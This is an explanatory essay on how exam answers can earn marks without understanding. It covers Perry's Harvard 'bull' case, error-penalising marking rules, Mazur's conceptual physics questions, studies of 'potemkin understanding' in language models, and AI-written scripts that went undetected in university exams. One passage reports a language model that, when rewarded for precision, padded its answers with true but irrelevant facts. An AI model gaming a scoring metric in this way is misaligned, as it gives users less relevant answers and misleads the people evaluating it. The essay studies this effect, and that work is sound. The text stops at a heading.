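# Plausible exam answers without understanding, and marking rules that penalise wrong statements

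## How a written answer can earn marks without understanding

A free-form exam answer is one that the candidate composes, rather than picks from given options as in a multiple-choice test. It can be anything from a phrase to an essay. The marker usually scores it against a marking key, a list of the points that may earn credit. Teachers like free-form questions because composing an answer takes more than recognising one, and because they can follow the candidate's reasoning. But the marker has to infer the candidate's understanding from the text, and a candidate who understands little can still write sentences that match the key. The same answer may also contain false statements, which many marking schemes ignore. Teachers have long had to decide how to score such answers, and people who test AI models now face the same problem.

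### Guessing in prose

In a multiple-choice test, an examiner can estimate how many right answers came from guessing. Suppose a test has 40 questions with four options each, and a candidate knows 20 of the answers and guesses the rest. On average, the guesses produce five right answers and 15 wrong ones. The examiner can estimate from the 15 wrong answers that about five of the 25 right ones were lucky guesses, but can't tell which five.

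The examiner can't make such a count with prose, because the candidate decides which claims to make. Someone who knows three points out of six can write about those three and omit the others, leaving gaps but no mistakes. A candidate can also write sentences too vague to be wrong, or put down everything that might be relevant and leave the marker to find the parts that earn marks. *Preparing Effective Essay Questions* (Reiner, Bothell and colleagues, 2002), a workbook for teachers, lists among common misconceptions the belief that essays eliminate guessing. According to the workbook, candidates bluff instead, using methods that include vague generalities, padding and name-dropping.

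Vague answers can earn marks because markers often read charitably. Cambridge International, a British examining body, gives its markers the abbreviation "b.o.d." (benefit of the doubt) for an answer that is "not wholly satisfactory" but that seems to the marker to do enough for the mark. This is fair to a candidate who understands the point and writes clumsily, but a candidate who has only a hazy idea of it can get the same mark. The University of Toronto, in *Strategies and Tips Regarding Essay Questions on an Examination*, also warns instructors that students who write a lot can seem to understand more when there are many essays to grade and little time.

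*Precision First* (Epting, 2011) describes a case where a marker did not give a student the benefit of the doubt. L. Kimberly Epting, an experimental psychologist, had asked an introductory class for the main advantage of an experimental study over a correlational one. (Of the two, only an experiment can support a conclusion about cause.) One student wrote that in an experiment "you actually test something", and later protested his mark on the grounds that he had underlined "test" twice. Epting had given the answer no points because correlational studies test something too.

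Epting worries more about the students who write everything down. Many of them, complaining about lost points, told Epting that experience had taught them to check a question's subject and then "write pretty much everything [they] know". They were confused when a page of accurate, related information earned no credit because it never addressed the question. Epting admits to having had the same habit as a student, because filling the page had generally worked. According to *Writing Better Essay Exams*, a guide for university teachers, it is not unusual for instructors to reward quantity over quality, or to reward "all about" answers that list facts.

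Two master's theses in biology at the University of California San Diego examined how students answer free-form exam questions. Nedjat-Haiem (2019), in *Helping Students Write More Effectively*, asked students in a human reproduction course what strategies they had used. "Include as much info as possible" made up 11.8% of the strategies they reported, and including only what was important made up 17.9%. In that course, a student who failed to answer a question could still get 0.5 marks out of 3 for one relevant statement, so an extra sentence could earn marks, and irrelevant material lost none. Dominguez (2020), in *Why do Students add Extraneous Information on Free Response Exams*, interviewed 26 physiology students whose scripts contained irrelevant material. 58% said they had known the answer and were trying to maximise their points, 38% had been unsure what the question wanted, and 23%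 mentioned that teachers had taught them to write a lot. This course did not penalise irrelevant material either.

Padding is weak evidence of ignorance. Nedjat-Haiem found that students with higher scores padded less, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.61, but the method counted every written answer that scored zero as containing irrelevant material, which would produce part of that correlation by itself. Dominguez found almost no relation between padding and score in the physiology course. Epting describes a student who was asked in a study session to define a concept. The student offered a theory, then an experiment, then two more false starts, and finally a good definition. A marker who had only the first attempts on paper could not have told that the student knew the material.

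### Words that go together

The tactics above explain how a candidate hides a gap, but not how someone with no grasp of a subject can produce the right words. The economist Robin Hanson offered an explanation in *Better Babblers* (2017), on the blog Overcoming Bias. He treats knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate, such as which word best follows the one, two or more words before it. The same idea applies at larger scales, such as which kind of sentence should follow a certain kind of opening sentence. Correlations among a few items are "low order", and they are easy to learn from enough examples. Other knowledge depends on what Hanson calls "deep" structures, which can't be built from low-order correlations, however many someone learns.

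Hanson had spent eighteen years as a professor, trying to teach a deep structure of concepts. In Hanson's experience, the median student mostly learns low-order correlations instead: which words to use, which words tend to go together, and which combinations sound favourable. These associations often suggest the correct answer. But when the deep answer to an exam question differs from the one the associations suggest, most students usually get it wrong.

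The post contains no sample question, but price ceilings can serve as an example. A student who has learned that "price ceiling" goes with "shortage" can write a decent paragraph about rent control. If the question is what happens when the government caps the price of bread at twice what shops currently charge, that student may still answer "shortage", but anyone who can work through supply and demand will see that the cap changes nothing.

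Hanson uses the word "babbling" for talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations. He says babbling isn't meaningless, but ignorant audiences often credit the speaker with more understanding than they have. Even a knowledgeable examiner may read at the level where babbling succeeds when checking an answer for six phrases from a key. The post's evidence about students is one teacher's impression, with no count of who failed which questions. Some of these students may also have understood part of the deep structure and fallen back on association because they were in a hurry, and their wrong answers would look the same as those of students who understood none of it.

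### Paying for "I don't know"

A candidate with time left and no idea of the answer has little reason to leave a blank. In *An Application of Economics to Teaching*, Friedman calls it rational to write something, in the hope that the professor will mistake a bogus answer for a real one badly expressed and give it partial credit. This wastes the student's and the marker's time, and it makes the results noisier because the marker may reward a bluff or mistake another student's clumsy but honest answer for a bluff. A teacher writing for Faculty Focus, a site about university teaching, realised that partial credit was rewarding "obfuscation and blather" and discouraging a simple "I don't know".

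David Friedman's solution is to give marks for abstention, which means leaving a question blank or replying "I don't know". On his exams, an unanswered question earns 20% of its marks, so a student who expects their best bogus answer to earn less than that does better to leave the question blank. Any reward for abstaining or penalty for wrong answers sets a break-even confidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the student's probability of being right is above that level.

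An instructor of *CS/ECE 374 A*, an algorithms and computation course at the University of Illinois, followed a similar policy for 20 years. Students who wrote only "I don't know" received 25% on any required problem, but a blank page didn't qualify. The instructor dropped the policy in spring 2020, while still believing that an honest admission of ignorance shows more mastery than a completely wrong answer. Students who lacked confidence were taking the 25% when they could have written something worth more. Others spent effort guessing whether a partial solution would earn more than 25%, and some struggling students answered "I don't know" to most of the final exam. The instructor also mentions "some evidence", without giving it, that the policy was unfair to women and to students from underrepresented minorities. Friedman's argument assumes that students can estimate what their answers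 are worth. Some students at Illinois couldn't, or didn't trust their estimates, so their scores partly measured their confidence.

### Four treatments of a false statement

When an answer contains a false statement, a marker can ignore it, let it cancel a mark earned by a correct statement, subtract marks for it, or give the whole answer zero. Teachers and examining boards have used or proposed all four.

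Positive marking gives credit for correct points and ignores wrong ones. Markers of the Cambridge IGCSE, a school qualification, must work this way. Under the 2024 version of their general principles, "marks are not deducted for errors" or for omissions. In its guidance on speaking exams, Cambridge International wants candidates to show the best of what they can do and not worry too much about mistakes. There is a good case for this approach, because a nervous candidate has no reason to hold back a half-remembered point that may well be right, and the marker doesn't have to check every stray claim outside the key. But a candidate who writes a false sentence then loses only the time it takes to write.

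Under AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2025) for A-level Biology, an English school-leaving exam, when a question asks for a set number of responses and a student gives more, each wrong response cancels a correct one. Neutral extra responses don't affect the mark. The rule is aimed at students who give, for example, five answers when asked for two, and it doesn't apply to false statements in every type of answer.

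*Overheads for Unit 7*, the University of Delaware's teaching notes on essay questions, makes a case for subtracting marks. It describes irrelevant or inaccurate facts as "risky to ignore" and suggests that teachers consider warning students of a penalty in advance. Without a warning, students used to positive marking would lose marks for a habit that earlier teachers had rewarded. Subtraction is also more flexible than cancellation, because the teacher can deduct half a mark or two marks and decide whether a total may fall below zero.

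The strictest marking schemes give no marks for an answer that contains an error. In *Some comments on Prof. Rogaway's grading*, the computer scientist Phillip Rogaway describes an "extreme" scheme in which the score is the number of problems that a student solves fully and correctly. He likes the idea in principle, because students ought to know when they don't know something, but he has never found it feasible. Instead, he gives less partial credit than many students are used to.

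### Two scripts

In a simple example, the marking key has six points, worth one mark each. A long script makes ten statements, of which four are on the key, three are true but not on it, and three are false. A short script makes three statements, all on the key.

| What the marker does with a false statement | Long script | Short script |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 4 | 3 |
| Lets it cancel one credit | 1 | 3 |
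| Subtracts one mark | 1 | 3 |
| Lets it void the answer | 0 | 3 |

The long script scores higher than the short one if the marker ignores errors, and lower under the other three rules. A deduction of more than a third of a mark per error is enough to reverse the order, because the long script scores 4 − 3*d* with a deduction of *d* marks per error, while the short script scores 3. Cancellation and a one-mark deduction give the same result here, but they would differ on a script with one correct point and three errors. Cancellation would leave that script at 0, and subtraction would take it to −2 unless the teacher stops at zero. Under Rogaway's extreme scheme the short script would also get nothing, because it covers only half of the key.

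A single mark does not distinguish precision from recall. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are true, and recall is the share of the wanted points that the answer contains. The long script has a precision of 7/10, or 0.7, and a recall of 4/6, or about 0.67. The short script has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A marker who ignores errors is scoring only recall, so a third script with the same four correct points as the long script and no errors would also get 4.

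Precision has its own weakness because padding can raise it. If the writer of the long script added ten true but irrelevant statements, precision would rise to 17/20, or 0.85, even though the three errors remained. An examiner also can't tell from the two figures what either writer knows. The writer of the short script may have known the other three points but doubted them, or may never have heard of them. The three false statements in the long script could be sincere mistakes or bluffs.

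A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Its answers can mix correct points with hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Anyone who scores these answers therefore has to choose among the same four treatments.

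## The Harvard student who earned an A- for an essay on a book he had not read

All four rules depend on the marker finding false statements, and a candidate can write a whole essay with hardly any. William Perry's *Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts* (1963), written for a Harvard faculty collection on exams, describes an example from the university. Perry directed Harvard's Bureau of Study Counsel and had spent many hours with students who were ashamed of high grades for work they considered dishonest.

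### Building an essay from a name and a title

Perry calls the student Metzger. He was a third-year mathematics student who liked acting, and one November day he was waiting for a rehearsal that nobody else had turned up to. A friend came past on his way to a social science test, and the two walked in together, still talking. Someone sternly told them to take their seats. Metzger wasn't taking the course, but he wrote "George Smith" on the answer booklet and started on the questions.

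He got a D on the objective questions, which Perry attributes to probability, and an A- on the essay. His friend, who knew the book in detail, got a C+, as did much of the class.

The essay question offered a choice of two books, Margaret Mead's *And Keep Your Powder Dry* and Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People*. Each came with one favourable and one unfavourable comment for students to discuss. Metzger had read neither book. He chose Gorer's because the title gave him some idea of what it might be about, and he sided with the favourable comment because that seemed safer.

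Metzger then guessed from the name Geoffrey that the author came from an English-speaking culture, probably England. He had heard that Mead was a social anthropologist, so he guessed that Gorer was one too. Gorer was in fact an English anthropologist. From these guesses and the title, Metzger inferred that the book was an anthropologist's description of his own culture, or one close to it. He reasoned, with some help from mealtime conversations about cultural relativity, that training gives an anthropologist some distance from such a culture but does not completely free him from the biases he grew up with. Metzger concluded that the book offered fresh insights into American culture, and that it portrayed Gorer's character as much as the Americans'.

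None of this depends on the book's contents. A student could replace Gorer's name with Mead's and keep the argument, since she was an American anthropologist writing about Americans.

When the story came out, Metzger faced probation for breaking a rule against sitting examinations in other people's courses. A member of the disciplinary board pointed out that this had been an "hour-test", not an examination, and the board only admonished him.

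### What Perry remembered

Perry did not have the script and quotes it from "vivid memory". The student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, had covered the case in 1949, and Joel Raphaelson's *Undergraduate Passes Examination* differs from Perry's account in ways that affect the argument. Raphaelson names the student as Edward Messner, who signed himself Dick Rosen. (Below, "Messner" refers to the newspaper's version and "Metzger" to Perry's.)

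The test had three questions worth 20 marks each. Messner got 18 for the one on Gorer, and nine and four for the others. His total of 31 out of 60 earned him a C+. Raphaelson gives no mark for the friend, so Perry's memory is the only source for the comparison between the A- and the friend's C+. Perry may have attributed Messner's C+ to the friend.

The essay's prose is also much more impressive in Perry's account than in the newspaper's, published 14 years earlier. In Perry's version, Gorer is "only partly freed from his embeddedness in the culture he is observing". The conclusion in the newspaper expresses the same idea by saying that the book is, in a way, "partly a study of the author as a person, too". Raphaelson quotes only the conclusion, though, and the rest may have contained a better argument. The marker called the answer "excellent!!" and recommended an article on anthropology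 and the humanities for its similar point of view. Messner had also taken one course in the same department, on sociological theory, so he had some familiarity with this kind of thinking.

### Bull and cow

Harvard students already called writing like Metzger's "bull". Perry defines bull in its pure form as "relevancies, however relevant, without data". The writer discusses the frames of reference (the viewpoints and assumptions within which people make observations) that would give the facts their meaning, but gives no facts. There was no slang for facts on their own, so Perry suggested "cow", meaning "data, however relevant, without relevancies".

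Perry illustrates the difference with the statement that Columbus discovered America in 1492. A student who gives the date as a plain fact and adds nothing is writing cow. Another student might ask whose calendar gives the year 1492, or what the word "discovered" assumes about Leif Ericson's earlier visit and the people already living there. These are good questions, but a student could also use them to hide that they had forgotten the date.

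For a straight A, Perry wanted the frame of reference and the facts to work together. He says many diligent students mistakenly believe that a good answer contains the right amount of each. When he tried to explain the problem to them, they often took him to mean that they hadn't "put in enough generalities". But a paragraph of generalities after a list of dates doesn't explain the dates.

Perry also noticed that markers treated bull and cow inconsistently. They usually gave cow a C, even though it was obvious, because they were reluctant to fail someone who had worked so hard. They always gave bull an E, a failing grade, when they detected it, but tended to grade it highly when they did not. Perry thought the high grades came partly from relief, because after an evening of reading cow, a marker is inclined to trust a student who seems to understand the problems of the field. A bluffer therefore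 risked failing for the chance of a grade like Metzger's A-.

An anonymous marker gave a different account in *The Grader Replies*, a 1962 letter in The Harvard Crimson. Vague generalities get a C-minus because they are tedious, and facts get A's, even if they aren't especially relevant. The letter is satirical and Perry's account is one man's impression, so it's hard to know how often Harvard markers rewarded bull.

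Perry reports that for five years, all new students at Harvard and Radcliffe, the neighbouring women's college, graded two answers to the same history question and gave their reasons. One answer was full of dates and, by Perry's estimate, 99% cow. The other had hardly any dates and was a good essay, though a reader could easily mistake it for bull. The official grades were C+ for the first and B+ for the second. Each year a larger majority of the students agreed with the faculty, and a growing number gave the first answer an E. Perry took this as a sign that the better schools were encouraging pupils to inquire.

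He gives no figures, though. The exercise suggests that new students had learned to prefer an argument to a list of dates. Because neither essay was bull, it can't show whether they or the faculty could distinguish a good essay with few facts from a bluff.

### Whether the essay deserved its grade

Perry defended the marker, whom he knew. He argued that if a C was right for students who knew the book's details but never related them to the methods of social anthropology, then Metzger deserved at least as much, and probably more. He added that even if Metzger and the diligent students should all have failed, Metzger's E would still have been a "better" E.

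Perry thinks a liberal education should teach students how people in other fields organise what they know. Metzger, a mathematician, had identified a problem that anthropologists do face. Perry therefore counts good bull as partial knowledge and cow as "total ignorance, or worse", and he proposed that Harvard stop giving Cs for cow. In his experience, students who understood how knowledge depends on a frame of reference were well placed to learn the content quickly and retain it. He worried more about students who worked desperately hard and still believed that knowledge was a collection of facts.

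Perry thought something similar happened in the sciences. A talented physics student's analysis of how to collect partial credit in advanced exams confirmed his impression that physics instructors often reward "operations structurally similar" to those in a good essay. He doesn't give an example, but one might be a candidate who sees that a problem calls for conservation of energy, writes down the equation and can't solve it. That candidate knows something about the problem and, unlike Metzger, has committed to an equation that the marker can check.

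Perry's defence is hard to accept because the question was about a particular book. Metzger wrote that Gorer offered fresh insights, but his only grounds were a favourable comment on the question paper. He would have written the same if the book had been dull or badly wrong. His general point about observers may count as knowledge of anthropology, but he was making a sensible guess when he applied it to Gorer.

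The essay was evidence of ability. Martin Harry Turpin and colleagues studied bullshitting, which they define as communication meant to convince or impress "without concern for truth". According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), two studies with 1,017 participants found that people who were better at bullshitting tended to be more intelligent, and that observers also judged them to be more intelligent. Metzger also seems to have worked out most of his points, unlike Hanson's median student, who has mainly learned which words go together. The A- may therefore have been a fair estimate of his intelligence, but a course exam is usually supposed to measure what students have learned from the course, and he had attended none of it.

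Perry makes a good case that a list of facts shouldn't automatically earn a higher grade than an intelligent discussion without them, but the case for an A- is much weaker. By his own account, a straight A is for work that joins a frame of reference to data, and Metzger got a grade just below that with no data. If bull is partial knowledge, a B or a C seems more appropriate.

### What a penalty would have done

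Suppose the marker had subtracted marks for false statements. Raphaelson quotes seven sentences from Messner's conclusion, so we can search them for facts that a marker could have checked.

| What the sentence claims | Checkable facts | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The book is not the greatest he has read, but has distinction | None | |
| It is a man's honest inquiry into America, Americans and people | The author is a man and the subject is America | Yes |
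| It is, in a way, partly a study of its author | None | |
| What Gorer wrote and how he wrote it both matter | None | |
| It shows modern America through the ideas of a modern man | The author and the America he describes are modern | Yes |
| We can see both pictures and how they interact | None | |
| We are richer for it | None | |

Only two of the seven sentences contain facts to check, and those facts are all true. Messner could have inferred them from the question paper. A penalty for wrong statements, however large, would not have lost him any marks here. The most misleading part is the first sentence's suggestion that he had read the book, which a marker couldn't check from the script.

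Perry's version of the conclusion wrongly implies that Gorer was born into the culture he was observing. It refers to biases he had developed "in his interaction with this culture since his birth", but Gorer came from London. A strict marker could take off a mark for this, reducing a score of 18 to 17, while a charitable one would take "this culture" to mean the English-speaking world. Metzger would have failed only if this one error voided the whole answer.

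A conclusion is often the vaguest part of an essay, so the part that the newspaper left out may have contained more claims that could be checked. But Messner said he had written as "the Harvard man who doesn't stoop to mere detail", which suggests that it didn't contain many.

The friend would have risked losing more marks under a penalty for wrong statements. Suppose his essay made 30 factual statements about the book, each with a 95% chance of being right. On average, he would make 1.5 errors and lose 1.5 marks at one mark per error. If a single error voided the whole answer, and the errors were independent, he would have only a 21% chance of keeping any marks. Both rules would widen the gap in favour of the student who hadn't read the book.

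A charitable marker may also give credit for a vague sentence. Donald Carswell's *Beating the System* (1950), a humorous guide for Harvard students, recommends vague sentences such as "Hume brought empiricism to its logical extreme." A student can write this without knowing anything Hume wrote, and he is very hard to contradict as long as he never defines empiricism.

Honest people also become vague. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust how precise they are to balance accuracy against informativeness. Someone unsure of a year might name the decade instead. They did not study exam essays, but a penalty for errors would give candidates another reason to be less precise. The marker might then see fewer false statements simply because candidates had claimed less.

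Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into a related problem when they rewarded a language model for making true statements. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Like Metzger, it had little information about its subject and filled its answer with safe material from the surrounding field. In a later test, a reward for precision alone raised the share of true statements from 45.0% to 69.7%. But another model, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, which the researchers attributed to less relevant facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that common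 scoring methods still give credit for true but irrelevant claims. Filtering these out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that gave long answers.

A question that required specifics would have been a bigger problem for Metzger than a penalty. In Perry's account, the marker asked in the margin whether he could have "pinned these observations down a bit more closely", but gave him the A- anyway. In the newspaper's version, the marker asked for "another point or two" and took off two marks. The question could have asked for two of Gorer's observations about Americans, and for an explanation of how an English upbringing might have influenced each one. Metzger would then have had to leave the observations out and lose the marks, or invent them and give the marker something false to penalise. His friend could have listed the observations, but would also have had to explain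 them. Asking for facts of any kind wouldn't be enough, because a student could give whatever names and dates came to mind.

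## Questions that separate a good explanation from understanding

Students can memorise facts and procedures too, so a question that requires specifics may still leave a marker unsure what they understand. Some teachers and researchers have therefore asked a second question about the same idea, in a form the students haven't rehearsed.

### Two questions about electric circuits

Eric Mazur began teaching introductory physics at Harvard in 1984. His students did well on problems he considered difficult and gave him good evaluations. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls seeing little wrong with the class. In 1990 he read articles by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes about students who could recite Newton's third law, which says that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Most could also use it in calculations, but many still believed that when a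 heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force.

Mazur gave his own class Halloun and Hestenes's test. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught "or by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on the test than on a midterm about rotational dynamics, which Mazur had thought was far harder.

He then started pairing a simple conceptual question with a harder calculation about the same physics in the same exam. Question 5 on a spring 1991 midterm asked students to find one current and one voltage difference in a circuit with two batteries and several resistors. They had to set up and solve two equations using Kirchhoff's laws, the standard rules for currents and voltages in a circuit.

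Question 1 needed no calculation. Its diagram showed three identical bulbs, A, B and C, in series with a battery, and a switch that let the current bypass C. Students had to say what closing the switch would increase, decrease or leave unchanged. Closing it makes C go out, and the battery then drives current through two bulbs instead of three. If each bulb's resistance stays constant, the current rises by half, and A and B get brighter.

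Students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the bulb question and 6.9 on the calculation question. For 52% of them, the two scores were within three points of each other. Another 39% did substantially worse on the bulb question, and only 9% did worse on the calculation. Some students scored zero on the bulb question and 10 on the calculation. Mazur saw the same tendency in many other pairs of questions that semester.

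More than 40% of the students believed that the current from the battery would stay the same, splitting in two at one junction and rejoining at the other. The table shows how someone with that belief would answer.

| Part (two marks each) | Correct answer | Answer if the battery's current doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of A and B | Increases | Stays the same |
| Brightness of C | Decreases (C goes out) | Decreases |
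| Current from the battery | Increases | Stays the same |
| Voltage across each bulb | Increases for A and B, falls to zero for C | Stays the same for A and B, decreases for C |
| Power used by the circuit | Increases | Stays the same |

Such a student gets the part about C right and loses most or all of the other marks, which fits the large number of students who scored 2. One misunderstanding could lose a student eight marks, so the gap between the two averages depends partly on how Mazur divided the question. But the misunderstanding was serious, and many of the students who had it still solved question 5. They could apply Kirchhoff's laws as a procedure without correctly understanding what the current does.

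Students at the University of Washington had similar trouble, according to *Lillian C. McDermott*, an account of physics education research there. Schoolteachers did much better on similar problems after working through a course module that began with batteries and bulbs. This suggests the simple questions weren't tricks, since people who had learned the subject differently could answer them.

Penalising wrong answers on question 5 would not have helped Mazur with the students who got full marks, because their calculations contained no errors.

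### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on language models, asking them to define a concept and then use it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme where they should have. When the researchers asked, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call such failures "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

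A short exam can test a person's understanding because people tend to make a few predictable mistakes, out of the countless ways they could misunderstand a concept. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

In the paper's formal definition, *X* is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*, so a person who gets the keystone right understands the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone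 right but its interpretation differs from *f*\*.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. The mathematics requires slightly less, only that every misunderstanding a model might have causes at least one wrong answer in *S*, even if no person would have that misunderstanding. But examiners choose their questions with human mistakes in mind, so they can't assume the questions will also catch a model's mistakes.

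The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then faced three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether something was an example of the concept. The reported failure rate was 0.55.
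- **Generating:** writing an example that met certain constraints. The models failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it became, or stopped being, an example. The models failed 40% of the time here too.

The classification figure is double the actual error rate of about 28%, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a 28% error rate would mean it guessed on about 55% of the questions.

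### Whether people have the same gap

One objection is that people also learn definitions they can't use. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams, and criticises the study for having no human baseline. If students can recite Newton's third law and still get the question about the truck and the car wrong, as in Mazur's class, reciting the law isn't a keystone for people either.

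Mancoridis and colleagues reply that humans who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made. But the models should be compared with people who can give the definition, some of whom may not understand it. The researchers also tried counting a keystone as passed only if the model gave correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and this improved the models' later performance only modestly. That makes it harder to blame the gap on too easy a keystone, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

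Some of the tasks also have problems. The test of psychological biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias, and some cases must have been judgement calls. A generating task might ask for an example of a literary technique that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". A model could understand the technique but fail one of the other requirements.

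The LessWrong post also accuses the researchers of inflating the numbers by doubling them. It halves the figures for all three tasks, which gives 20% for generating and editing, but the researchers doubled only the classification figures, according to a note in the paper. A failure rate of 40% on generating and editing is high, even if some people would do badly too.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the models' ideas are often incoherent as well as wrong. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to say which the result was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did so only about 2% of the time but got about 24% of the classification questions wrong. So incoherence explains much less of R1's classification errors. R1 may have had a consistent misunderstanding,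 as Mazur's students did, or disagreed with the labels.

In the study, a model's correct definition of a concept was poor evidence that it could use the concept. I don't think the study shows that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person could.

### Newer models and grid puzzles

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the method to newer models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of the original 32 concepts. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

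In addition to the standard test, Beger and colleagues asked models to write a program for the rule, judge whether five other pairs followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the standard puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 solved 73% and 63%. The five models passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles.

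Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time if its results were independent. The extra tasks also changed the ranking. Kimi did worse than MiniMax on the standard puzzles but passed all five extra tasks almost twice as often (39% against 21%). Gemini and Claude had similar standard scores, but Gemini scored about 21 points higher on the extra tasks.

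The researchers also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. This low figure is unsurprising, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. A more useful figure would be how often models with a correct program failed the other tasks. The study also has no proper human comparison, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might have done better at a higher setting.

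In one of its experiments, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and gave it five more attempts, either one at each task or all five at the same task. The varied attempts exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, and the repeated ones 20.2%. Without the task of making up a new pair, the difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%). Varying the type of follow-up question may therefore help less than asking more questions.

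Results for a smaller model also show that one correct answer can be weak evidence of understanding. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), each puzzle had ten test grids that followed the same rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid on 93% of puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

### AI scripts among the students' scripts

Two studies published in 2024 tested whether markers would notice AI answers in real university exams. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used fake student accounts to submit 63 GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023, without editing the wording. Markers flagged four of the 63 for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went undetected.

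The undetected AI scripts scored a little over five percentage points higher than the students' on average, or just over half a degree class. They did worse than most students in the one final-year module, but the researchers had submitted only three scripts there. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, tried something similar with a supervised criminal law exam. He generated ten scripts, copied them out by hand and mixed them with those of 225 students. According to InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks*, he used GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. None of the five tutors who marked the exam suspected anything.

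Alimardani's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam* (University of Wollongong) reports that the AI-generated answers did well on the essay question and worse on questions that needed in-depth legal analysis. One part of the exam gave candidates a case study and asked how likely a prosecution was to succeed. A candidate can write a decent essay on a familiar topic from general knowledge, but a case study has new facts, and the candidate has to work out which law applies to them.

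The results also depended heavily on what Alimardani gave the models. For five scripts, he pasted in only the questions. Three of these failed, two barely passed, and on average they beat only 4.3% of students. For the other five, he added detailed prompts and relevant legal material, and they beat 39.9% on average. The best two scored 73.3% and 78%, above the student average of 66%. Missing material may therefore explain some of the weak answers, but ten scripts are too few to separate its effect from that of poor reasoning.

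Models have improved greatly since 2023. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, says that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems or make progress on them. A strong current model may therefore get a good mark because it can do the work, so the mark alone is not evidence that it lacks understanding. To show a lack of understanding, an examiner would need to find related questions that the model gets wrong.

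When a person hands in the model's answer, the mark doesn't show what that person knows, even if the answer is excellent.

### Explaining a paper on video

STOC is trying to deal with this problem for its 2027 conference. Its committee worries that authors can now produce strong papers without understanding the research problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results well or answer questions, so their talks would be of little use to the audience.

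STOC therefore requires a video for every paper, in which at least one author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last about 20 to 30 minutes, and the author must be visible and present it in person. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and for the research itself. If they don't upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

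Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and they still mainly assess the paper. But they may reject it for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. This rule is harsh on someone who has proved an important theorem but explains it badly.

The video also can't show whether an author can answer questions, which was one of the committee's worries. An author could have a model write a clear script, then rehearse it and deliver it well. Ten minutes of live questions would be a better test, because the author couldn't prepare every answer. The video should still catch authors who don't understand their own paper well enough to present it. The committee describes all the new policies as experiments.

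A conference would need to ask live questions aloud, with the author in view. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that people chatting by text with a human and a suitably prompted AI system were no better than chance at telling which was which. If a conference sent authors written questions, it could again end up assessing their chatbot's answers instead of their own understanding.

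### What follow-up questions cost

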